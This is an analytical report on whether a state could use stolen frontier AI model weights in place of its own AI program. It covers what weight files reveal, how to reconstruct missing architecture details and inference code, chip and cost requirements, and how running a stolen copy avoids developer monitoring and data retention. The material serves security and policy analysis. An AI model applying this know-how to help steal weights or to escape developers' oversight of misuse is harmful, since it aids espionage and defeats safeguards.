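# Stolen frontier model weights as a substitute for domestic AI development

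## What a thief of model weights gets, and what is missing

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Developers keep them in ordinary computer files, which anyone who can read them can copy exactly. Producing the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, takes enormous spending on chips, data and research. A state that has not spent that money could try to steal the files instead, which raises the question of whether a copy can replace a national AI program.

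The question matters most to states that have no share in anyone else's program. A joint international project would pool several states' chips, money and researchers to develop frontier AI under common rules. A state might be excluded because the members distrust it or treat it as a rival, or it might stay out because it refuses the inspections and limits of membership.

### How a model becomes a file

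A large language model is a long, fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. The design of that sequence is called the architecture. Text goes in as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and each token becomes a list of numbers. The model repeatedly multiplies these lists by large grids of other numbers, the weights, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are worthless. In the first phase, called pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next token, and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. Much of the next phase, post-training, is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

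Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. The model produces a token, adds it to the text so far, and goes through the whole sequence again to produce the next one. Fine-tuning means training the finished model a little further on a small dataset to change its behaviour or add a skill.

Training a frontier model is expensive, but each use of the finished model is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, collected estimates for the models of the day. Training was estimated to take thousands of GPU-years for OpenAI's GPT-4 (a GPU-year is one chip running for a year) and to cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Processing a thousand tokens with a finished model was estimated to cost less than half a cent. These figures are old, but the gap between training and inference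 costs still makes theft attractive. According to RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power for inference to use the model without restriction or monitoring.

### What the files show

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard drive. In 2024, RAND put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow.

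The files contain tensors, which are blocks of numbers with fixed dimensions, and the dimensions alone reveal much of the architecture. If the first tensor measures 128,000 by 8,192, the larger number is almost certainly the vocabulary size, the number of distinct tokens the model can handle, and the smaller is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. If a group of tensors with identical shapes then recurs 80 times, the model has 80 layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, the thief can also count the sub-networks.

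The tensors usually have names, too. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion, starts from a hypothetical unreleased model about which nothing is public. One participant pointed out that a thief would at least see a list of the tensors and their sizes, very likely with informative names, and that some file formats also record details of the architecture. A bare list of numbers is harder to interpret than a saved program object, which includes the structure of the network.

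The tensors don't record parts of the architecture that have no learned numbers. The standard example is the activation function, a simple function applied between the multiplications, without which the whole network would collapse into one large multiplication. The tensors also don't record how many experts each token passes through, or how the model divides attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones, into parallel "heads". A width of 8,192 could be 64 heads of 128 numbers or 128 heads of 64. Developers normally write such settings into a small configuration file, so a thief who copies the whole folder has them, but one who copies only the tensors has to guess them.

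Participants in the forum discussion disagreed by several orders of magnitude about how hard it would be to guess the missing details. One thought that if the model uses a standard activation function, the same in every layer, a team could try each candidate and run benchmarks, but that brute force over every possible design would fail because a frontier model has too many tensors. Another guessed that the work would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many novelties the architecture contains. That participant said that getting Google's open-weight model Gemma to work properly took a fair amount of effort, even with a published paper and a faulty implementation to start from.

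These are guesses from a forum, and the top of that range looks far too high for most models. Unlike an inventor, a thief can check each guess quickly, because the stolen model predicts ordinary text very well with the right settings and usually doesn't with the wrong ones. A nearly right guess is a more realistic problem. Language models tolerate a surprising amount of damage, so a team could end up with a working model that is somewhat worse than the original and not know it. The team can compare its model's answers with the original's if the developer sells access, but not if only the developer's staff have ever used the model.

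All this assumes a thief who takes only the weights. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is far less information, which an engineer can remember, and many more people need to know it. Several people in the forum discussion made the same point about code, and the person who asked the question concluded that "stealing the weights" is usually shorthand for stealing the weights and whatever else is needed to run them. The weights-only theft is therefore a limiting case, but it is still the right place to begin because it shows what each further item adds.

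### What the files lack

The weights alone do not include the inference code, the software that loads them, spreads them over many accelerators (the chips that do the arithmetic) and keeps those chips busy while serving many users at once. A skilled team can rebuild a working version, mostly by adapting capable open-source serving software to an unfamiliar architecture. Matching the developer's speed and cost is harder, because the developer may have spent years tuning its code to its own chips, and an outside state may have different ones. A thief may also lack the tokenizer, a small file, often stored beside the weights, that records which fragment of text each token number stands for. Reconstructing it would be laborious but probably feasible, much like solving a substitution cipher, because the model's predictions show which tokens tend to follow which.

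The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It lets a model that would otherwise only produce text and stop open files, run programs, look at the results and carry on for hours. The harness is among the easiest missing pieces to replace, because it is conventional software, there are many public examples, and a team can improve it by trial and error on the stolen model itself. The developer's best harness may still reflect a lot of experience with that particular model, so the thief's first version will probably get less out of the model.

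A copy taken from a server that answers users' requests will also lack the optimizer state. This sounds worse than it is. The most common family of training algorithms, Adam and its descendants, keeps two running averages for every weight. Write *g* for the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. At each training step the algorithm updates

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

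and then moves the weight against the gradient by an amount proportional to m/√v. Weights with steady gradients move confidently and weights with noisy ones move less. At four bytes per average, this state takes up four times as much space as weights of two bytes each, and inference has no use for it. Nobody can compute the lost averages from the final weights. But with settings that are usual for language models (β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95) the averages reflect only the last few dozen steps, so a team that starts them again from zero, with small steps at first, soon has usable values. The loss costs a little care at the start of further training.

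The training data are a larger gap. A model can repeat scattered passages that it has memorized, and someone who holds the weights can measure the probability it assigns to a given text, which gives a hint of whether the text was in the training set, but neither method comes close to recovering the whole set. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes, several times the likely size of the model. It also notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, so the data were never under one company's exclusive control. A state with money and engineers can therefore assemble a comparable body of text. It will have more difficulty filtering and mixing that text into good training material, and replacing whatever the developer paid experts to write.

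In post-training, models are trained in reinforcement-learning environments, which consist of tasks, simulated workplaces and the programs that score the attempts. A programming environment might contain a code project with a bug and a set of tests that pass only once the bug is fixed. The stolen weights reflect training on thousands of these exercises but do not include the exercises themselves. A skilled team can build substitutes, with help from the stolen model, where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. For tasks that need an expert to judge the answer, such as a chemist or a lawyer, the team must find those experts. It must also learn which exercises are worth including, which the developer learned by running many experiments, most of which presumably failed.

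Once the inference code runs, the thief can use the model as it stands without the training data, the environments or the optimizer state. Those matter only for training, especially for training the next model.

### Weights and insights as separate targets

The last missing item is the knowledge of how to do all of this. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition covers the whole life of a model. Pretraining insights include architectures, ways of cleaning data at scale and scaling laws (rules for how performance grows with model size and computing power). Post-training insights include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the training. Insights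 for running finished models include harnesses and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that they take up less memory. The definition excludes raw data and the weights themselves.

RAND focused on weights in 2024 for two reasons. Weights uniquely combine everything that went into a model, including the computing, data and algorithms, so a thief who has them can skip those prerequisites. They are also comparatively easy to defend, because they are bulky, they sit in known places, and most people who use a model never need direct access to them. A company can keep all copies on a few guarded servers.

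Know-how cannot be kept in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight as existing at the same time in code, internal documents, messages between colleagues and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Researchers have to share an insight to use it, and one that fits in a few sentences can leak in a conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted did not think that important insights were naturally harder to leak. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, was a compact idea that could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

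The report bases its case for the value of insights on efficiency. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Training compute also grew about fivefold a year. Together, these trends increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year, so a state that misses the algorithmic gains falls behind even if it buys chips at the same pace as everyone else. However, the efficiency estimate covers progress across the whole field, including published methods, so it overstates what any single company's secrets are worth to a thief.

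The report's central comparison is qualitative. A weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", while an insight gives a "generative advantage" that carries over from each generation of models to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A thief who had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have made every later model of his own much more usable. In that respect, they judge some insights to be more valuable than any single model.

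They add that a stolen recipe is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, a condition that may matter more to an outside state than the comparison does. Their example of a country getting around limited hardware is China, where DeepSeek released models in late 2024 and early 2025 that rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Yet the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, and the report cites analysts who put the company's spending on hardware well above $500 million. DeepSeek could use good ideas because it already had a large cluster and people who knew how to use it. A state with neither would get more from the weights than from the recipe, because using weights requires less hardware and expertise.

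Some of the stolen or missing insights give an advantage for only weeks before other developers find them, and some for years. A skilled team could reconstruct many of the missing ones, given time and enough computing power for experiments, but doing so would amount to running the domestic AI program that the theft was supposed to replace.

### Can the thief ask the model?

A thief might try to recover the missing know-how by questioning the stolen model, since its training data may have included information about how it was built. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that this would usually work, because the weights show the architecture "but not much else". He makes an exception for models that were trained on the developer's internal documents or that keep learning while the developer's staff use them. Trade secrets could end up in the weights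 of such models, and a thief could extract them with well-chosen questions.

A commenter under the post was more sceptical, arguing that today's frontier models do not recite the methods behind them, probably because those methods are not in the training data. Even questioning a copy from before post-training, which has not yet learned to refuse anything, might not reveal them. The commenter thought the weights could still provide information about the architecture and perhaps some of the training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only, in a footnote, that access to the weights can reveal some of the innovations that went into them.

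The two sides disagree mainly about a factual question, whether developers train their models on internal code and documents. Companies seldom disclose this. They have a reason to do such training, because a model that knows the company's own code is more useful to its engineers, and that reason is strongest for a model that staff use for AI research. They also have a security reason to keep internal material out of any model they sell. A thief who could get an internal research model would therefore probably learn more by questioning it than by questioning a model on public sale.

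Even then, the thief would need to check the answers. A language model asked for its training recipe will readily produce a fluent, plausible one put together from published papers, and a thief cannot tell by reading it which parts are recalled and which are made up. Finding out takes experiments, which again require chips and skilled people. Questioning the model might give a capable laboratory a list of ideas worth trying, but it seems unlikely to give a weak laboratory an AI development program.

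Banerjee remarks in passing that an intruder who reaches a frontier developer's weights has probably taken many of its algorithmic secrets too. If he is right, the thief would learn more about those secrets from reading the stolen documents than from questioning the model.

### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international panel of experts, reported no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It pointed to a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both became available to the public, and neither was a case of a state secretly acquiring a rival's model.

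American politicians have since asked AI companies for more information. In letters published on 30 April, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) asked the heads of nine companies how they guard against Chinese espionage and disloyal insiders, whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have a policy of telling the government about threats. On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to ask OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, reported Khanna's warning that a theft by China could wipe out the American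 lead in AI with a single click. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

Khanna's warning equates the weights with the lead itself. The story's definition of weights is also too broad, since it includes the code that makes a model work. With both the weights and that code, a thief could have the model running quickly, but would still lack most of what the developer needs to build its successor.

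Alper also noted that few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on their models' outputs without obtaining the weights. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) on 20 November attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. In political debate, people often call both practices theft without distinguishing them.

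The closest recent case to a theft of model weights was an ordinary crime. In October 2026 intruders twice broke into systems of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models, many of them open-weight, for more than 10,000 business customers. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money, and that the second came through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. The company said the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The business magazine Inc. Russia also includes model weights in the company's list of compromised data, but does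 not say whose they were. Fireworks does not develop frontier models, and where its customers adapt open-weight ones, anyone can already download the originals. The episode shows that weights can be taken through a supplier, but it is not evidence that a frontier model's weights have been taken this way.

The lack of a confirmed case is good evidence that nobody has openly used a stolen frontier model, but much weaker evidence that nobody has one. A state that had stolen one would have good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee points out that exposure would harm it diplomatically and would push developers to tighten their security, perhaps preventing a second theft. He also describes how a developer could recognize its own model if a thief offered it to the public. The developer would train the model beforehand to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then enter the phrase and check the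 response. It could not run this test on a model in a government data centre with no outside users.

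## The chips needed to run a stolen model

A state with a complete copy of a frontier model still needs accelerator chips to run it. The number depends partly on the model but mostly on how much work the state wants from it. One server can run a very large model for a handful of people, while serving a large economy would take hundreds of thousands of chips.

Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, is a good public stand-in. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights), of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and estimates that its reasoning trailed the frontier by about three to six months. DeepSeek designed the model to run efficiently, so a stolen frontier model could well need more hardware.

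### Memory

An accelerator works at full speed only on numbers that sit in its own fast memory, so all the weights have to fit there:

memory for weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 3.2 terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, 1.6 terabytes at 8 bits, and 0.8 terabytes at 4 bits. AI chips usually come in servers of eight. Eight Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1.13 terabytes, so the 4-bit version fits on one server and the 8-bit version needs two. Newer chips hold more. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for running language models. Its set of recipes, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, includes a server with eight AMD chips of 288 gigabytes each, which together hold 2.3 terabytes, enough for the 8-bit version.

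Rounding weights to fewer digits usually makes a model slightly worse. DeepSeek limited the damage by rounding the weights during post-training, so that the model adapted to it. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a profile of the model by a chip research firm, DeepSeek stores the experts at 4 bits and most other parameters at 8, so the files are somewhat larger than 0.8 terabytes. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a guide to running the version released in August, puts them at 832 gibibytes, or 893 gigabytes. Someone who steals a model stored at 16 bits can round it too, but may lose more quality without the extra training. Keeping all 16 bits would take four times as much memory as rounding to 4.

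The rest of the memory holds conversations. To choose the next token, the model relates it to the earlier ones, and repeating all the earlier arithmetic each time would be very slow. The server therefore keeps intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, in what engineers call the key-value cache. The full sum is

total memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × tokens per conversation × bytes per token

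The last factor depends heavily on the architecture. vLLM calculated that a million-token conversation takes up 9.62 gibibytes in V4 Pro at 16 bits, and about half of that in practice, or roughly 5 kilobytes per token. The design of DeepSeek's previous model would have needed 83.9 gibibytes. DeepSeek puts V4's cache at about 2% of the size of a common conventional design, which implies that a conventional model of the same depth would need around 250 gigabytes per conversation of that length. That is more than the roughly 235 gigabytes left on eight H200s after loading the 4-bit weights. A thief can't choose the stolen model's architecture, and if its cache were less compact, the same server could handle far fewer long conversations.

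Software also affects how much conversation the chips can hold. At 5 kilobytes per token, 235 gigabytes should hold more than 40 million tokens, but NVIDIA's guide puts the capacity at only about 3.1 million, or three conversations of maximum length. This is probably in part because serving software often keeps copies of the same data on several chips. vLLM limits conversations on eight H200s to 800,000 tokens because each chip holds its own copy of some of the weights. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a guide to the April version, capped conversations at 86,016 tokens on the same type of chip because memory was limited.

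Running a model on Huawei's chips, the most likely alternative for a state without access to Nvidia's, takes more servers. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* guide for Huawei hardware lists the minimum for a 4-bit version as two servers with eight 128-gigabyte units each, or four servers with eight 64-gigabyte units each. Either setup has about two terabytes of memory.

### Speed

A model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing many tokens at once, and the chips' capacity for arithmetic usually sets the pace. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token the chips have to fetch the active weights from memory, and they can do the arithmetic faster than the numbers arrive. For a single conversation, the upper limit is therefore

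tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory. *Why Everyone in China Wants an AI Inference Chip* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) gives the H200's bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight H200s can read 38.4 terabytes per second. V4 Pro's 49 billion active parameters take up 49 gigabytes at 8 bits and 24.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Reading them once per token limits the eight chips to about 800 tokens per second at 8 bits and 1,600 at 4 bits. If every token used all 1.6 trillion parameters, the limit at 4 bits would be 48 tokens per second.

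Real systems are much slower than that, because the chips have to exchange results in each of the model's 61 layers and run many small programs for each token. NVIDIA advertises just over 150 tokens per second per user for V4 Pro on a rack of 72 newer chips.

Serving many people at once is more efficient, because one reading of the weights can produce a token for each of them. In a mixture-of-experts model, the gain is smaller when there are only a few conversations. V4 Pro has 384 experts in each layer and sends each token to six of them, so different conversations need different weights. With a few hundred conversations, nearly every expert is in use and the server reads all 893 gigabytes at every step. Eight H200s would take about 23 milliseconds per step, or 43 steps per second. Five hundred conversations would then get 43 tokens per second each, or about 21,500 in total, if the server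 had enough memory for all of them and could do the arithmetic fast enough.

A small system can seldom process such large groups of conversations when the model is working as an agent, using tools to carry out a long task, because each call to the model includes a long history of the agent's earlier work. NVIDIA tested V4 Pro on four setups of eight or sixteen chips, using recorded agent traffic with a median of 64,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens per call. The setups could handle only four to ten conversations at a time while giving each user at least 50 tokens per second.

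The two stages also suit different chips. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running the model on the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. The H20 has fast memory but less computing power than Nvidia's newest chips. LMSYS, a group that develops open-source software for running models, used the 96-gigabyte version to read prompts and the 141-gigabyte version to write answers, since writing requires keeping the cache of every open conversation. A state restricted to weaker chips can therefore run a large model, although it will need more of them.

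### From one server to a national economy

The best public estimate for a larger installation is based on a leak. In a transcript that circulated in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, August 2026) calculates that these chips would form about 42 of Huawei's supernodes, each of which links 384 chips into one machine, and would draw about 23 megawatts. It estimates that they could process 6.9 trillion V4 Pro tokens a day in theory, and 3.1 to 4.8 trillion after allowing for downtime and uneven demand, or 190 to 300 million per chip.

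These figures are modelled and include the prompts, documents and conversation history that the model reads. In NVIDIA's agent traffic, each call involves 64,400 tokens, of which the model writes 400. At that rate, the theoretical 6.9 trillion tokens a day would cover 107 million calls and include about 43 billion tokens of new text.

A government analysis unit would use very little of such a fleet. Suppose 500 analysts each use two million tokens a day, enough for about 30 calls with long documents. Together they need a billion tokens a day, which four or five chips can process, or 10 to 16 if everyone works during the same eight hours. At this scale, the amount of hardware depends on memory, because the model doesn't fit on four or five Huawei chips. It needs at least two Huawei servers, which would also roughly cover the demand. Small installations are less efficient than supernodes, so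 a careful planner would buy a few more servers.

The number of chips needed to run 100,000 AI agents depends almost entirely on how many tokens each agent uses. An agent that makes one call a minute for eight hours, at 64,400 tokens per call, uses 31 million tokens a day. Running 100,000 of these agents would need most or all of the 16,000-chip fleet. The table shows results under other assumptions, using the realistic range of throughput and the fleet's average power per chip.

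| Tokens per agent per day | Calls per agent per day | Huawei chips for 100,000 agents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 | 330–520 | 0.5–0.7 MW |
| 10 million | 155 | 3,300–5,200 | 5–7 MW |
| 31 million | 480 (one a minute for eight hours) | 10,000–16,000 | 15–23 MW |
| 185 million | 2,880 (one every 30 seconds, day and night) | 62,000–96,000 | 89–137 MW |

The largest uncertainty is how to count text that an agent sends repeatedly. In NVIDIA's test, about 90% of each prompt was already in the cache from earlier calls, so the server didn't have to process it again. If Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate covers only newly processed text, the chip counts in the table could be up to nine times too high. A model larger than V4 Pro would need more chips. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. At 4 bits it would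 not fit on eight H200s, and with twice as many active parameters as V4 Pro, it would probably process about half as many tokens per chip.

A national economy's demand is another 10 to 100 times larger. Tech Buzz China cites the Chinese government's figure of more than 140 trillion tokens a day for the whole country in March 2026, over a thousand times the level of early 2024. Running all of that through V4 Pro would take about 470,000 to 720,000 of the Huawei chips and 0.7 to 1 gigawatt of power. Much of the traffic presumably goes to smaller models, and running it all through DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash would take 130,000 to 200,000 chips. Demand is also growing quickly. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reported 180 trillion tokens a day in June for its own services alone, more than the national figure for March.

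China can consider numbers like these because, by one industry estimate, suppliers shipped about four million accelerators there in 2025. Few other states outside the American supply chain have a comparable stock, and the size of a state's stock greatly affects how much it would gain from theft.

The choice of chip affects the total, though less for running models than for training them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one Nvidia GB300 chip can do the inference work of about three of Huawei's new Ascend 950DTs, and the training work of eight to ten. Energy use per token is about the same for the GB300 and the 950DT, but roughly three times higher for Huawei's older 910C. In a public test whose shorter prompts and better-tuned software favoured Nvidia, a rack of 72 GB300s processed 79 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the 100,000 agents that make a call every minute would need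 about 40 racks, or 2,800 chips.

### Moving a model to another maker's chips

The same weights can in principle run on any accelerator because the arithmetic is the same, but their speed depends on kernels, small programs that carry out one step of the arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. Engineers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and those kernels don't run on Huawei's Ascend chips. If a developer has tuned a model for one maker's chips, a thief using another maker's chips has to rewrite much of this software, even after stealing the developer's inference code.

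DeepSeek's technical report describes part of this work for V4. The experts are spread over many chips, so each token has to travel to its six experts and back, and the chips can end up waiting for one another. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a single kernel that splits the experts into small groups, so that the chips can send tokens to the next group while computing the results for the current one. The engineers checked the scheme on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and reported that it made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than a good implementation without it. They published only the CUDA version, for Nvidia chips, so anyone who wants the same gain on Huawei's chips has to write the kernel again or get it from someone who already has.

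According to the report, DeepSeek replaced most of the hundreds of small operations in the model's architecture with combined kernels, which it wrote in a specialized language called TileLang. vLLM's developers did similar work when they added support for the model. For one group of steps, their combined kernel ran 10 to 20 times as fast as the naive version. The gain for the whole model is much smaller, but a port that runs correctly without this kind of optimization can still waste a large part of an expensive fleet's computing capacity.

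Number formats are another obstacle. DeepSeek trains in an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's 910C can't process directly. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham explain that DeepSeek has run its models on that chip by converting the weights to 8-bit integers. Conversion is routine, but doing it carelessly makes the model slightly worse. Huawei's newer 950 series supports the floating-point format.

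Experience with V4 suggests that porting takes a skilled team from days to months. SemiAnalysis found that the model ran poorly on AMD's software at first but improved greatly within a month through the work of AMD's engineers. Even Nvidia's own inference program did not work well, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of the program's code. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, reported that several Chinese chipmakers had V4 running and tuned on the day of its release, whereas non-Nvidia chips had typically lagged by months.

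However, the Chinese chipmakers had help. Tech Buzz China cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek gave them, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model so that they could prepare their software. Thieves get no such help from the developer, and they can't ask the open-source community to fix bugs in a stolen model. A state with its own chipmaker could have that company's engineers adapt the software in secret. A state that buys its chips abroad would do better to use the same kind as the developer, if it can get them.

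### How much of the cost theft avoids

Sella Nevo, who directs the RAND center that produced the report on securing weights, said in an August 2024 podcast interview that running a model cost almost nothing compared with training one (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). He used the same estimate as RAND's report, under half a cent per thousand tokens, and called the computing "negligible". He also considered knowing the architecture and having people who could deploy the model minor matters compared with producing the weights.

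Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this could change. He started from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Such models perform better when they use more tokens, so a developer can improve results by using more computing power each time the model runs instead of training a larger one. Ord considered a scenario in which training stayed at about the level of GPT-4 while the computing power for each use grew a hundredfold. Theft would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he says has been falling about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and running it as widely as its developer does would cost far more than training it.

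Ord also points out that if each task uses a hundred times more computing, a given fleet of chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. The owner can instead use less computing per task and accept worse answers. His rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference computing improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training computing. By that rule, a thief who can use only a hundredth of the developer's computing per task gets, from the same weights, the performance of a model trained with about 25 times less computing.

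Two developments since 2024 support him. Reasoning models now write long chains of intermediate steps, and agents call the model repeatedly, rereading their history each time. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu said agents need tens to hundreds of times more tokens per task. Tokens have also become cheaper, which supports Nevo's argument. Half a cent per thousand tokens is $5 per million, while DeepSeek's reduced prices for V4 Pro are $0.435 per million tokens read and $0.87 per million written. But a six- to elevenfold price cut doesn't offset a hundredfold increase in use.

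How much this matters depends on the scale of use. If *T* is the cost of training and *I* the cost of running the model over the period in which it is useful, theft saves

share of total cost saved = T ÷ (T + I)

These estimates assume a training cost *T* of $200 million, close to the 2024 estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a year of use at DeepSeek's price for reading. The 500 analysts would spend about $160,000 on use, so theft would save more than 99.9% of the combined cost of training and use. For the 100,000 agents that make a call every minute, use would cost about $490 million and theft would save 29%. At China's national volume, use would cost $22 billion and theft would save less than 1%. If training cost $2 billion instead, theft would save 80% for the agents and 8% at the national volume. A thief's costs may differ from DeepSeek's prices, which overstate the cost of rereading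 cached text and probably understate the cost of running a larger frontier model.

Nevo and Ord are therefore mostly right about different uses of a stolen model. Nevo said in the same interview that he worried most about someone using one to do "something terrible", which may take only a few copies. Running costs are still negligible for that purpose. Ord's argument applies to a state that wants the model to do a large share of its office work or research.

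His argument is weaker as a reason for such a state to build its own model. A domestic model of the same design would cost just as much to run, so a state that steals one still saves the whole of *T*, however much it spends on inference. Heavy inference spending does make the choice between theft and building matter less, because the state pays the same bill for chips and electricity either way.

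The argument also assumes that developers spend the extra computing when people use the model. Ord considers the alternative, in which they spend it during training, and finds the effects more ambiguous. This case may favour the thief because of how reinforcement learning works. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that modern reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating possible answers, which is inference, and the results end up in the weights. A thief gets the benefit of all that computing without having to do it. Developers now spend extra computing both during training and when people use the model, so neither of Ord's scenarios describes current models on its own.

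### Rationing in China

In 2026, Chinese companies had good weights but too few chips to meet demand. Caixin Global reported in April that a severe shortage of computing power was forcing Chinese developers and cloud companies to slow their services, ration access and raise prices, while demand for coding assistants was growing especially fast.

An AI-generated digest that Caixin published with the article gives details by company. In January, Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their previous level. It raised prices in February and March, and was refunding customers by April. Moonshot repeatedly restricted access to its Kimi model, and DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March. Over the Spring Festival holiday, ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant to save chips, and Alibaba's AI unit suspended non-essential work across departments.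 In April, Alibaba's cloud business stopped selling its basic coding package.

All these companies had their own weights, the inference code and the engineers who wrote it, which is more than a thief could hope to take. DeepSeek had the same problem with V4. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the company expected limited throughput until Huawei shipped its new supernodes in large numbers in the second half of the year.

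American restrictions on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China caused only part of the shortage. Caixin's digest also mentions that Anthropic stopped covering outside agent tools under its Claude Code subscription in April because they used too many tokens. It describes the factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google, as the main bottleneck for new data centres, with new plants due to start production only in 2027 and 2028. A state that stole a model today but lacked chips could not quickly buy enough of them, even if nobody restricted its purchases.

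The Chinese companies were rationing services for millions of paying customers, though, and a government could put its own needs first. By Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's estimate, the 16,000 chips allocated to DeepSeek could run tens of thousands of busy agents. A government could requisition those chips for a stolen model, but DeepSeek's customers would then lose most of that capacity.

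## What a working copy gives a state at once

Frontier developers sell access to most of their models, and a state that can't open an account in its own name may be able to open one through a front company. The immediate value of a stolen copy is therefore what it lets the state do that a paid account doesn't. If the developer has not put the model on sale, this includes everything the model can do.

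### What a paying customer can't do

A state that runs a stolen model on its own machines keeps control of its data. Customers of a hosted model send every prompt and document to someone else's servers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company required 30-day retention of customer data for the model so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, and monitored use to shut down the successful ones. An intelligence service can't put classified files through such a system without handing them to a foreign company, and even its questions would reveal what it knows and what it is looking for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists control over sensitive data among the benefits of running open-weight models on one's own machines, and the same applies to a stolen model.

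Developers also watch for hostile use. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company first noticed in mid-September 2025. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that the company banned the accounts in every case and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. These reports include only customers who were caught, so they can't be used to estimate how many were not. Still, a state that relies on a hosted model for a long operation risks losing access partway through and having the developer pass on what it saw.

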